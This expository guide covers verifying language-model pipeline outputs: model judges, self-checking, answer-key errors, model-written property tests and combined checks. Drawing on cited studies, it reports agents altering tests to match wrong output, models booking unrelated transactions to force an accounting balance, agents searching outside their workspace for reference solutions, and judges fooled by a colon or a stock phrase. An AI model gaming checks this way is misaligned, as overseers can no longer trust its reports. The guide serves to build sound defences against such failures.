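| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
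|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

On average, the agents passed 90% of their correct solutions. But only about half of the solutions they passed were correct, because most first solutions were wrong and the agents passed almost 40% of those too. The checks were still worth making, since accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last.

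This is consistent with the weak results for self-checking elsewhere, because Luo and colleagues counted a check only if the agent gathered evidence from its environment. In one run, an agent wrote a formal proof that the order of addition does not matter. The compiler rejected the proof, and the agent used the error message to fix it. Models in the earlier studies lacked this kind of outside feedback. A pipeline can supply similar feedback by giving its judge a calculator, a search tool or the results of the rule-based checks, as long as the judge cannot overrule a failed check.

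GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 detected a smaller share of their errors than the average agent did, although they repaired more of those they found. One likely reason is that a stronger model's remaining errors are subtler. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 older models judge one another's answers and found that the judges caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models. Upgrading the models in a pipeline is therefore likely to lower the judge's detection rate.

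### Confidence inside the model

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has more information about its errors than its verdict reveals. Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions without tools or written reasoning and got 75.5% right. It then judged each answer and gave a second one. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its second answers were still more accurate, at 79.2%, largely because it rarely rejected a right answer.

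Kumaran and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity just after each answer and trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, on that activity. The probe predicted the verdict better than the language model's stated confidence did, even though it used only activity from before the prompt asked for a verdict.

The probe also weakly predicted which revisions would succeed. For wrong answers that the model had changed, it scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence and verdict were no better than chance. A pipeline could use such a signal to allow only promising revisions, but 0.61 is too weak to rely on. Reading the signal also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online service usually do not provide.

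### Which way judges err

Model judges tend to accept wrong answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checks used in training language models. The review also found that rule-based checks that compare an answer with an answer key tend to reject correct answers written in an unexpected format. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based check accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

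*SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, reports that 60 to 65% of its three best judges' errors were accepting wrong answers. They also rejected some correct solutions that used unusual notation. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that model judges give credit for unfinished work, so a long partial solution can pass.

One exception, cited by Gupta and Joshi, is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The next table applies the rates from several of these studies to a pipeline with 900 correct and 100 wrong answers. It compares the consequences of those rates, but it can't be used to compare the quality of the models because the studies used different tasks.

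| Judge | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Verifier gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B on its own trivia answers | 32 | 18 | 2.8 |
| Eight models on their own reasoning, single judgment | 68 | 298 | 5.0 |
| Ten agents with tools on their own solutions | 61 | 88 | 5.5 |
| Model judge on mathematics problems | 66 | 146 | 5.7 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 98 | 353 | 9.6 |

Verifier gain doesn't account for the harm done by false alarms. The three judges in the middle have nearly the same gain, but one of them flags more than three times as many correct answers as another. A high false-alarm rate may be acceptable if a rejected answer only triggers a new attempt that takes little compute, but probably not if a person has to review every flagged answer.

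The false-alarm rate also depends on how hard the questions are. Zhou and colleagues found that judges rejected correct answers to hard problems more often than correct answers to easy ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% in the easiest. One cause is that the judge makes a mistake when it tries to solve the problem itself. A judge with a low average false-alarm rate can still reject many correct answers to hard questions, where people most need help.

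Some judges accept replies with no answer in them. Gupta and Joshi describe attacks that used a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. These raised the share of wrong replies that judges accepted to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. This weakness matters even without an attack, because a model call can fail and return an empty or truncated reply. Code should confirm that the answer contains a number and a unit before it goes to a judge.

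### Training models to judge

A model that is good at solving problems is not automatically good at judging answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One version earned rewards for solving problems, and the other only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. All the versions then judged solutions that a different model had written.

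| Model size | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to judge answers helped all three, by 5 to 17 percentage points. Training them to solve problems had mixed effects, although it helped the largest model almost as much as training to judge did. It is unclear whether the advantage of training to judge would persist in much larger models.

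The models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks, against 38.9% for the version trained to solve, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave that model its best average, 40.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that judges better spends less effort on checks that change nothing.

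Luo and colleagues trained models to repair realistic mistakes. A smaller model attempted a task, and a stronger one took over to check and repair the result. The smaller model was then trained only on the stronger model's part. This raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models by 10 to 17 percentage points, more than training on the stronger model's complete runs did, probably because the smaller model learned to handle the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

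Most people who build pipelines will not train their own judge. It is better for them to choose one by testing how well it judges, because a high score on a problem-solving benchmark is a poor guide to how often a model raises false alarms.

### When the model is more reliable than the answer key

All these rates depend on an answer key, which can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

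Several more apparent errors by the model came from subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions, which the researchers found when they consulted the experts. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

GPT-6 Astra was solving the problems, not judging other answers, but the result affects how to interpret a disagreement between a model and an answer key. Suppose an expert's answer key is wrong on 5% of questions and a model is wrong on 2%, with independent errors. Leaving aside questions that both get wrong, the key is wrong in 72% of disagreements. If the model were wrong on 10% of questions, the key would be wrong in only 32%. People should therefore recheck the key after a disagreement more often when the model is more accurate.

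Errors in the answer key also lower a good judge's score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of the answers that researchers had labelled wrong were correct. A perfect judge would accept those answers, so its measured detection rate on that data would be about 84%, and a judge that shared the key's mistakes would score higher.

Rechecking only the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree misses any mistake they share. Anyone who maintains a set of test questions should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

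Sometimes the question is at fault. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify the conventions to use, so they accepted an answer under any convention the models had chosen. The electricity question has the same weakness if it does not state whether to measure at the socket or at the battery.

Even a very strong model raises false alarms, so its verdict should not be final just because it is usually right. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra failed on three more problems and wrongly labeled two of them impossible.

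The best way to handle a strong judge is to require a reason that someone else can check. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for research in economic theory, recommends treating every fault a model checker reports as something to investigate rather than a settled finding. Some of the checker's false alarms came from mismatched conventions or demands for unnecessary generality. In the electricity example, a judge might object that the list has six entries but the country has five regions, which code can confirm immediately. If the judge says only that the total "seems high", a reviewer has no specific claim to check.

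Chandra and colleagues avoided using a model judge for grading. Many of the original answers were formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so the researchers gave numerical values for the quantities involved and asked for a number that graders could compare. One problem asked how fast a hypothetical particle called the axion turns into light inside a material. The revised version specified the particle's mass and speed, among other values. A pipeline can often do the same and use a model judge only for answers that code cannot check.

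### Choosing the judge and the question

The first choice is whether to show the judge the reasoning or only the answer. If the judge sees only the question and the total, it can only compare the total with its own rough estimate, so it can catch fault A but not faults B and C. Showing the reasoning lets the judge look for the step that went wrong, but can also mislead it, because judges give credit for unfinished solutions and favour reasoning that resembles their own.

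A sensible compromise is to make two separate calls, one with only the answer and one with the working, and to flag the answer if either call finds a specific problem. This takes more compute than a single call, and either call can raise a false alarm, so it suits important answers best.

The wording also determines what the judge can find. The table shows what a competent judge should catch in the electricity example, assuming the question includes the yearly distance.

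| Question to the judge | What the judge sees | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this total plausible? | Question and total | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Does each region appear exactly once? | List of regional figures | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Does every input match the question, including its unit? | Question and working | Found | Missed | Found |

A narrow question usually works better than a general one when the designers know what can go wrong. In the tests with steel beams and turbine disks, for instance, models judged feasibility far better when they were asked only about feasibility. But a narrow question misses all other faults, so a general question is still useful for catching unexpected ones.

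Asking the judge about one criterion at a time also helps. Lu and colleagues prompted the judge to consider whether the answer was accurate, the reasoning sound and the reply complete, and then to give a single verdict. A judge following those instructions could reject a correct total because the explanation was poor. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes two common errors by frontier models: accepting partial evidence as enough and adding requirements that nobody set. Stating exactly what counts as a pass should reduce both.

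The judge should normally come from a different model family than the model that wrote the answer. The results on verifier gain support this, and Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma was less lenient with answers it had not written and better at telling which were right. A judge from a different family can still miss errors, because frontier models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

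Lu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the meanings of whole solutions, but Tieman and Markou found that similarity in meaning did not predict shared failures. It is safer to test each candidate judge on wrong answers the pipeline has produced.

A more expensive judge is not always better. Zhou and colleagues found that when the answers came from strong solvers, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than a much smaller model did. Judges of similar overall quality can also differ in strictness. When judging research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often accepted near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and format. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change how many answers are flagged, even if the pipeline stays the same.

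Whatever the set-up, teams should test the judge on answers known to be correct before using it. Many models that caught every planted error in company accounts also flagged every error-free set. A test with only faulty accounts would not have revealed this. The correct answers should include some to hard questions and some in unusual but valid formats, because these cause the most false alarms.

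A small test can rule out only a high false-alarm rate. If a judge flags none of n correct answers, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean result on 100 correct answers therefore still allows a rate of about 3%, or 27 false alarms among 900 correct answers. Testing 400 with no false alarms would lower the limit to 0.75%. If the rate is too high, the pipeline can require several judgments to agree before it flags an answer. In Samanta and colleagues' tests, requiring all nine judgments to agree cut false alarms from 33% to 5% but also halved the detection rate.

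## Letting models write and run the checks

A pipeline that answers thousands of different questions needs more bounds, balances and relations than anyone has time to write, so a language model is the obvious choice to write them. The model must name a property that every correct answer has, turn it into code, and act on the result when the check fails. It can do one of these well and another badly. The table shows how this can happen with a check for fault B, in which the pipeline counts the smallest region twice.

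| Job | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Name a true property | The cars behind the regional figures add up to the national registry | Every region uses at least 0.4 TWh |
| Turn it into code | Count the cars in the list that produced the total | Count the cars in the original list of five regions, where nothing appears twice |
| Heed the result | Hold back the answer | Raise the tolerance from 3,000 cars to 150,000 |

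### Where useful properties come from

A property-based test checks a stated property on many generated inputs, often several hundred. It needs the property, a generator that produces valid inputs, and code that decides whether each output has the property. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared two systems in which a language model writes all three. Proptest-AI gives the model one function's documentation and asks for up to five properties, then for the tests. Agentic-PBT is an agent that also reads the code, runs its tests and rewrites any whose failures it judges to be false alarms. Earlier evaluations had covered only Python libraries, but this study used ten programs of five kinds, including the PostgreSQL database, the Clang compiler and the job scheduler cronie.

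Agentic-PBT, run mostly with Claude Opus 5, led to 180 bug reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs, with at least one in each of the ten programs tested. Another 44 reports matched bugs that others had reported after the model's training cutoff. Maintainers rejected 3 and have not yet decided on 68. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it includes some statement of what the result should be.

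These numbers make the raw tests look more reliable than they are, because a model first discarded the failures it judged to be false and the researchers then read every remaining candidate before reporting it. Two of the researchers also examined a separate, unfiltered sample of 30 failures from each system. Only 9 of Agentic-PBT's failures and 4 of Proptest-AI's pointed to real faults. At Agentic-PBT's rate, if a pipeline blocked every answer that failed such a test, about 7 in 10 blocks would be mistakes. The programs in the study are mature and have few bugs left, so the share of mistaken blocks should be lower for a pipeline that makes more errors.

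The properties were useful mostly because of their source. In a sample of 500 tests by Agentic-PBT, 78% of the properties came from the documentation and 14% from the code. For example, cronie's manual says that "*/2" in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line program that works out the schedule from the manual, then compared the program's output with cronie's own list. The test failed because cronie also listed a job at midnight on a Monday. An agent that had worked out the expected times from cronie's code would probably have reproduced the mistake.

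Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, ask of any check what someone would cite to defend its verdict. Two checks can have identical code even if one rests on a written specification and the other on a model's guess. A check based on the program's current behavior can catch later changes but not existing faults. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed used checks that rely on no specification.

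For a pipeline, the properties should therefore come from the question, the data definitions and published methods. A model that reads the pipeline's working first might mistake the 15,000 km a year in fault C for a property that every answer must have.

A test can check a property that every correct output has and still miss wrong outputs. For example, the output of a sorting program must be in order, but a program that loses half the list and sorts the rest passes that test. The test also has to confirm that the output contains the same items as the input.

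Other properties are hard to test because the program does not show the behaviour they describe, a problem that Naziri and colleagues call low observability. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not print how it has read a given line. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. An error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting. Most programs will not offer such a trick. Pipeline designers can avoid the problem by having the pipeline return more than the total, such as the list of regions, because a check cannot count the regions if the whole answer is "2.42 TWh".

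### Scoring properties by the bugs they catch

The share of planted bugs that a model's tests catch is a better measure of their quality than the number of tests. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Wahid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and are difficult to correct once in use. A tool planted the bugs by making small changes to contracts from a public library, such as replacing an addition with a subtraction. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

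Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, catching 26.0% of the planted bugs on average, against 31.7% for tests written by the library's own developers. It did this with three separate calls, one to explain the contract, one to list the properties in English and one to write the code. With a single prompt, it caught 15.5%. The comparison with the developers' tests is rough, because the models produced no usable tests for some contracts and the researchers repaired or set aside faulty tests by hand.

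Two of the faulty tests show how the first two jobs go wrong. One required two numbers to be equal whenever the first was smaller than the second, which is never true. Another called a byte-reversing function twice on the same bytes and checked that the results matched. That test would catch a bug only if it made the function give different results from one call to the next. Running the tests on one correct program and a few faulty ones exposes both mistakes.

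### Models that test their own code

A stricter score requires a test to accept a correct program as well as reject faulty ones. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) applied this score to 15 models, including very recent ones. Their 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Each task specifies in detail what a Python function has to compute. For each task, the models had five attempts to write the function and five separate attempts to write tests for it, all without running any code. The table shows three of the models.

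| Model | Functions that were correct | Tests that accepted the correct function and rejected the faulty ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing functions, but only half of its tests worked. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a correct function little more than half the time, yet came third at writing tests. Anyone choosing a model to write checks should therefore measure how well it writes them, as with model judges.

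In a second experiment, six models could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. They were Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model worked in both a minimal agent built for the study and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. Of the 1,020 runs, 926 ended with a function for the researchers to evaluate, and 249 of those functions (27%) were wrong.

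Hamdi and colleagues then asked why the agents' own checks had not prevented this. They read more than 20 of the failed runs and, with some trial labelling by models, drew up six categories. A run could fall into several of them. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each labelled all 249 runs, and GPT-6 Astra settled the 145 cases where the three did not fully agree.

| What was wrong with the checking | Share of failed runs | Example |
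|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a perfect cube. The solver failed on a distorted shape. |
| The agent relied on generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix and the response to rigid motion as confirmation. Its solver also failed on a distorted shape. |
| The tests shared the code's mistake | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading in the code and in the expected results. |
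| The agent altered a test or explained away its result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| The agent changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after passing its tests, and the result was an impossible negative strain. |
| The tolerance was too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

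Invariants can be too generic to catch errors. A correct solver must have all the properties GLM-5.2 listed, but a wrong formula can have them too, just as a balance check can pass when two errors cancel. In the electricity example, the equivalent checks would confirm that the total is positive, has a unit of energy and equals the sum of the list, and all three faults would pass them.

The two largest percentages are hard to interpret because Hamdi and colleagues labelled only failed runs, and many successful runs may also have had narrow tests and generic checks. The 73.1% therefore doesn't measure how much narrow testing raises the risk of an error. The shared mistakes and altered tests are more informative, because in those cases the test passed for a reason unrelated to whether the code was right.

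The researchers then gave the coding and the testing to different models. The tester wrote its tests from the task description and could run the coder's program but not read its source. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent written feedback with the names of the failed tests, and alone decided when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, all five attempts succeeded on 15 of the 17 tasks. Of the 85 submissions, 6 were wrong, compared with 10 of 85 when the models swapped roles.

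In one run with the roles reversed, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra then tried other loads and shapes. One of its tests moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point by that amount too. An interior point moved to the wrong place, and Claude Fable 5.1 traced the fault to a wrong derivative. Like other checks that change the input, this test used a known relation between input and output, and it found an error that comparison with the exact solution had missed.

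It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the roles, because the study did not run either of these two models as a single agent with tools. The gain over their unaided attempts, in which 17.6% and 12.9% of functions were wrong, also includes the benefit of running and revising code.

### What models do when a check fails

A model that writes its own tests must be able to correct them. Most of the sampled failures in the property-based study were caused by faulty tests, and an agent that could never change a test would break correct code to make faulty tests pass. But an agent that can change tests can also change correct ones, as Kimi K3 did. It can also stop testing for a bug it has found. In the property-based study, the agent found a real failure in a PyTorch function when the call named no dimensions to rearrange. It reported the failure, but its final test no longer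 generated such calls, so anyone who kept only the tests would have lost the finding.

In accounting, the same behaviour appears as a forced balance. In 2025 the New York company Penrose released AccountingBench, which tests whether models can close the monthly books of a real software business with millions of dollars in revenue. The benchmark covers a year of records and compares the models' figures with a certified accountant's. Public Accountant reported in *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later the errors accumulated, and overall balances ended up more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

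Penrose found that when models could not reconcile their books with a bank balance, they brought in unrelated transactions to pass the check.

Suppose the books show $48,200 and the bank statement shows $47,350. If a model records an unrelated payment of $850, the two balances agree and the check passes, but the original error remains and the books now contain a second one. The code correctly tested whether the balances agreed, but the model could adjust the balance in the books to make them agree. A stricter check would require every entry for the bank account to match one line of the statement by date, amount and reference. The unrelated payment would fail this check because it would match no line.

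Newer models still have trouble at this step, though the reported failure is different. In tests by Benchek and colleagues, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the graders' criteria on average. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that a model may correctly notice a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. Mercor classified reasoning errors as the main cause of 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures and 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A pipeline should therefore store each discrepancy in a separate record as soon as a model reports it, and compare that record with the final answer.

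### Fixing the checks in advance and hiding them

A solver cannot shape the checks to fit its answer if they exist before the answer does. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested an arrangement of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small online services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, along with its own tests for each. A verifier in a fresh conversation then wrote tests from the specification. In some versions of the experiment, the verifier also read the code, either from the start or after its first tests were final. The builder never received the verifier's tests, only the input that had caused a failure, what the program had done and which requirement this violated.

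The table shows the average share of 46 planted faults that each set of tests caught over five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation, from the specification only | 90.6% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation, with the code from the start | 93.7% |
| The same model in a fresh conversation, specification first and then code | 95.4% |
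| GPT-5.5, specification first and then code | 85.1% |

The rules the builder failed to test were typically subtle ones that it had implemented correctly. The fresh conversation's advantage came from two of the services. On equipment loans, every set of tests Claude wrote caught the same 14 of 15 faults.

Tests written from the specification alone caught slightly fewer faults than tests written with the code in view, so seeing the code seems to help. However, every program the builder wrote in this study was correct, so the study could not show whether reading a wrong program misleads the verifier, and a pipeline needs its checks most when the answer is wrong. Writing the first checks from the specification alone keeps them free of the code's mistakes, and adding more after reading the code can catch faults the first ones miss, as long as the later checks cannot replace the earlier ones.

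Leaving the checks out of the prompt is not enough to hide them, so the solver should also have no permission to read or change the files that contain them. In preliminary runs of the finite element study, agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their workspace, and the researchers had to move OpenHands into an isolated container.

Ordinary code should run the checks on the exact answer that the pipeline will release. In 15 finite element runs, an agent changed its code after the last test, and 14 of those runs used the minimal agent. The minimal agent accepted any submission if the most recent program had run without an error, even if the submitted function was a different version from the one in that program.

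### Validating and approving each check

In Sion and April's study, only 0.7 to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were actually wrong. Even so, requiring every test to pass would have blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 cases with the most thorough set of tests. Small error rates add up over many tests, as they do when a balance check tests every figure separately.

Each check should therefore prove itself on answers that someone has already verified, and on faulty versions of them, before it can block anything.

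```python
def validate(check, good, bad):
    # check(answer) returns True if the answer passes
    false_alarms = sum(not check(a) for a in good)
    caught = sum(not check(a) for a in bad)
    return false_alarms / len(good), caught / len(bad)
```

The next table applies this to five checks a model might propose for the electricity question, assuming the question states the yearly distance.

| Proposed check | Correct answer | Faults caught | Decision |
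|---|---|---|---|
| The total equals the sum of the list | Passes | None | Don't count it as evidence against these faults |
| Every region uses at least 0.4 TWh | Flagged | None | Discard |
| The total is below the country's electricity use | Passes | A | Keep |
| The cars in the list match the registry | Passes | B | Keep |
| The total implies about 18 kWh per 100 km | Passes | A, B and C | Keep |

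One correct answer is enough to show that the property here is false, but it can take many more to catch a property that holds for most correct answers. For example, this answer satisfies a rule that no region may use more than a third of the total, but a correct answer for a country with one dominant region would violate it.

The software that runs the checks also needs testing. Sion and April initially counted 323 of the verifiers' tests as invalid, but 282 of these had failed because the researchers' own program called them without the required arguments. The builder exposed the problem by rejecting the resulting complaints and explaining why. When software cannot run a check, it should report the check as "not run" so that nobody mistakes it for a failure or a pass.

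Finally, someone other than the solver should approve the properties. A second model is the cheaper option, but one from a different provider may not be better. In Sion and April's study, GPT-5.5's tests caught no more faults than the builder's own. The study compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just be a weaker tester. It also included no case in which the builder had misread the specification, which is where a different model should help most. A second copy of Kimi K3 might well have misread the material parameter the same way. The sensible choice is a different model that is at least as good at writing tests, always in a fresh conversation.

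A person is the better approver when the question is ambiguous. When the verifiers worked from the specification before seeing any code, they listed at least one open question in 91% of runs, such as whether a rule about upper and lower case applies to letters outside the English alphabet. For the electric cars, the open question would be whether to measure at the socket or at the battery. Testing can't settle that, but the person who asked the original question can settle it before the pipeline starts. Properties written in plain English take far less time to review than code, and approving one such as "the cars in the list must match the registry" requires no programming knowledge.

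## Combining the checks, testing them and acting on a failure

No single check covers every kind of error, so a pipeline needs several. But more checks mean more false alarms, and a failed check is useful only if the pipeline responds sensibly.

### The order of work

The checks that need the least time and compute should run first, because an answer that breaks a hard rule needs no further testing. Rule-based checks take milliseconds and need no model calls. Reruns and re-estimates come next, followed by model judges. People come last and should see only the answers that earlier checks flagged or could not settle. The table applies this order to the electricity example, assuming that the question states the yearly distance.

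| Order | Check | Extra model calls | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer has a number and a unit of energy | None | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 2 | The total is below the country's electricity use | None | Found | Missed | Missed |
| 3 | The cars in the list match the registry | None | Missed | Found | Missed |
| 4 | The total implies about 18 kWh per 100 km | None | Found | Found | Found |
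| 5 | Merging the regions leaves the total unchanged | At least one | Missed | Found | Missed |
| 6 | The total agrees with precise charging records | None, once someone has the records | Found | Sometimes found | Usually found |
| 7 | A model judge finds the total plausible | One | Usually found | Missed | Missed |

If the pipeline had looked up the distance itself, the fourth check would miss fault C, and probably only the charging records would reveal it.

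### Adding up false alarms and detections

If ten independent checks each flag 5% of correct answers, together they flag about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). False alarms come mainly from expected ranges, re-estimates and model judges, since hard bounds and exact balances add almost none.

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rejects a part's output if any of its checks fails. The checks rejected correct work in 21.6% of difficult programming tasks, which had about 17 checks each, but in only 1.0% of olympiad mathematics tasks, which had about 16. The number of checks therefore matters less than how often each one is wrong.

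Flagging an answer only when at least two of ten checks fail would lower the false-alarm rate from 40% to 8.6%, but it would miss a fault that only one check can detect. This kind of voting suits checks that all look for the same thing, such as several model judges.

The more the checks' misses overlap, the less combining them improves detection. If two checks each find 60% of errors, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% when their misses are independent, but only 60% when they miss the same errors.

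Singh and Pawar (2026) published enough detail in *The Hallucination Snowball* to measure this overlap. Their pipeline has four agents that in turn extract figures from company filings, calculate changes, write a report and review it. They planted 346 wrong figures just after the first agent, mostly dollar amounts that were 15 to 40% off. They then searched for them with a rule-based number matcher, which had the correct figures, and with language models, which did not. The last column of the table is calculated from the separate detection rates.

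| Pair of checks | Where they looked | Each alone | Either one | Either one, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number matcher and GPT-4o | First agent's output | 91.9% and 72.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Number matcher and GPT-4o | Final report | 67.1% and 50.9% | 76.3% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 | First agent's output | 72.5% and 75.7% | 87.0% | 93.3% |

The matcher and GPT-4o missed different faults in the first agent's output but often missed the same ones in the final report, probably because the wrong figures had by then turned into ratios and prose. The two language models missed many of the same faults from the start. Both missed the same 45 faults, about twice the 23 expected by chance. Adding Llama 3 70B to the best model, Qwen 3.5, found only 7 more faults. These results cover only detection rates, so some of the models may also have flagged many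 correct figures.

Anyone with a set of faulty answers can measure the same overlap:

```python
def missed_by_both(check1, check2, bad):
    # each check returns True if the answer passes
    miss1 = [check1(a) for a in bad]
    miss2 = [check2(a) for a in bad]
    n = len(bad)
    actual = sum(x and y for x, y in zip(miss1, miss2)) / n
    if_independent = sum(miss1) * sum(miss2) / n**2
    return actual, if_independent
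```

Adding judges can make the accepted answers less accurate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges give. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Extra calls make the accepted answers less accurate whenever they raise the acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more than that of correct ones, as they did here when all the problems were pooled. The effect averaged close to zero when measured separately for each problem. On graduate-level science questions, the extra calls were worth making because they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

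Checks combine better when they look for different faults. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested two rule-based checks on agents that gather figures with tools and report a total. One check recomputes the total from the figures the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. The first caught 60% of failed runs, and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs.

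### Testing the whole set with planted faults

A test of the whole set should plant its faults between parts, since those are the faults that step checks tend to miss. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start from runs whose answers someone has verified.
2. Plant one fault in a message between two parts. For example, remove the unit from the consumption figure, list a region twice or replace the distance with an outdated one.
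3. Let the rest of the pipeline run from that point.
4. Apply every check to the faulty answer and to the answer from the untouched run.
5. Record the detection rate for each type of fault, along with the false-alarm rate.

The third step matters because later parts can hide a fault, as the falling detection rates in Singh and Pawar's pipeline show. A later part can also repair the fault, and if the final answer is still correct, a check that passes it has not missed anything.

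Runs without planted faults matter just as much as runs with them, because they show how often a check raises false alarms. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs each type of planted fault with a control. In one pair, the faulty record omits a tool call that the control keeps. The score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged over 13 types of fault, so a check that flags everything scores zero. A check that gives no verdict counts as wrong on both versions, so it can't improve its score by abstaining on hard cases.

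The faults in the final test should also be new to whoever wrote the checks. Dubey wrote the two rule-based checks after looking at failures in the first batch of runs, so a second batch of 120 runs served as a fair test. With the checks unchanged, the detection rate fell from 96% to 93%, and there were still no false alarms in 64 correct runs.

### When real faults differ from planted ones

The share of planted faults that the checks find can be used to estimate how many real faults remain, but only if the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose the checks find 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%, and also 20 real ones. If they find real faults at the same rate, there were 25 real faults and 5 remain.

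Weighting the detection rate for each type of fault by how common that type is in practice gives a better estimate of overall detection than a test with equal numbers of each type. Suppose a set of checks always finds faults A and B but never fault C. It scores 67% on a test with equal numbers of each, but if 80% of real faults resemble C and the rest resemble A or B, it catches only 20% of them. Someone has to read a sample of real failures and sort them by type to estimate the weights.

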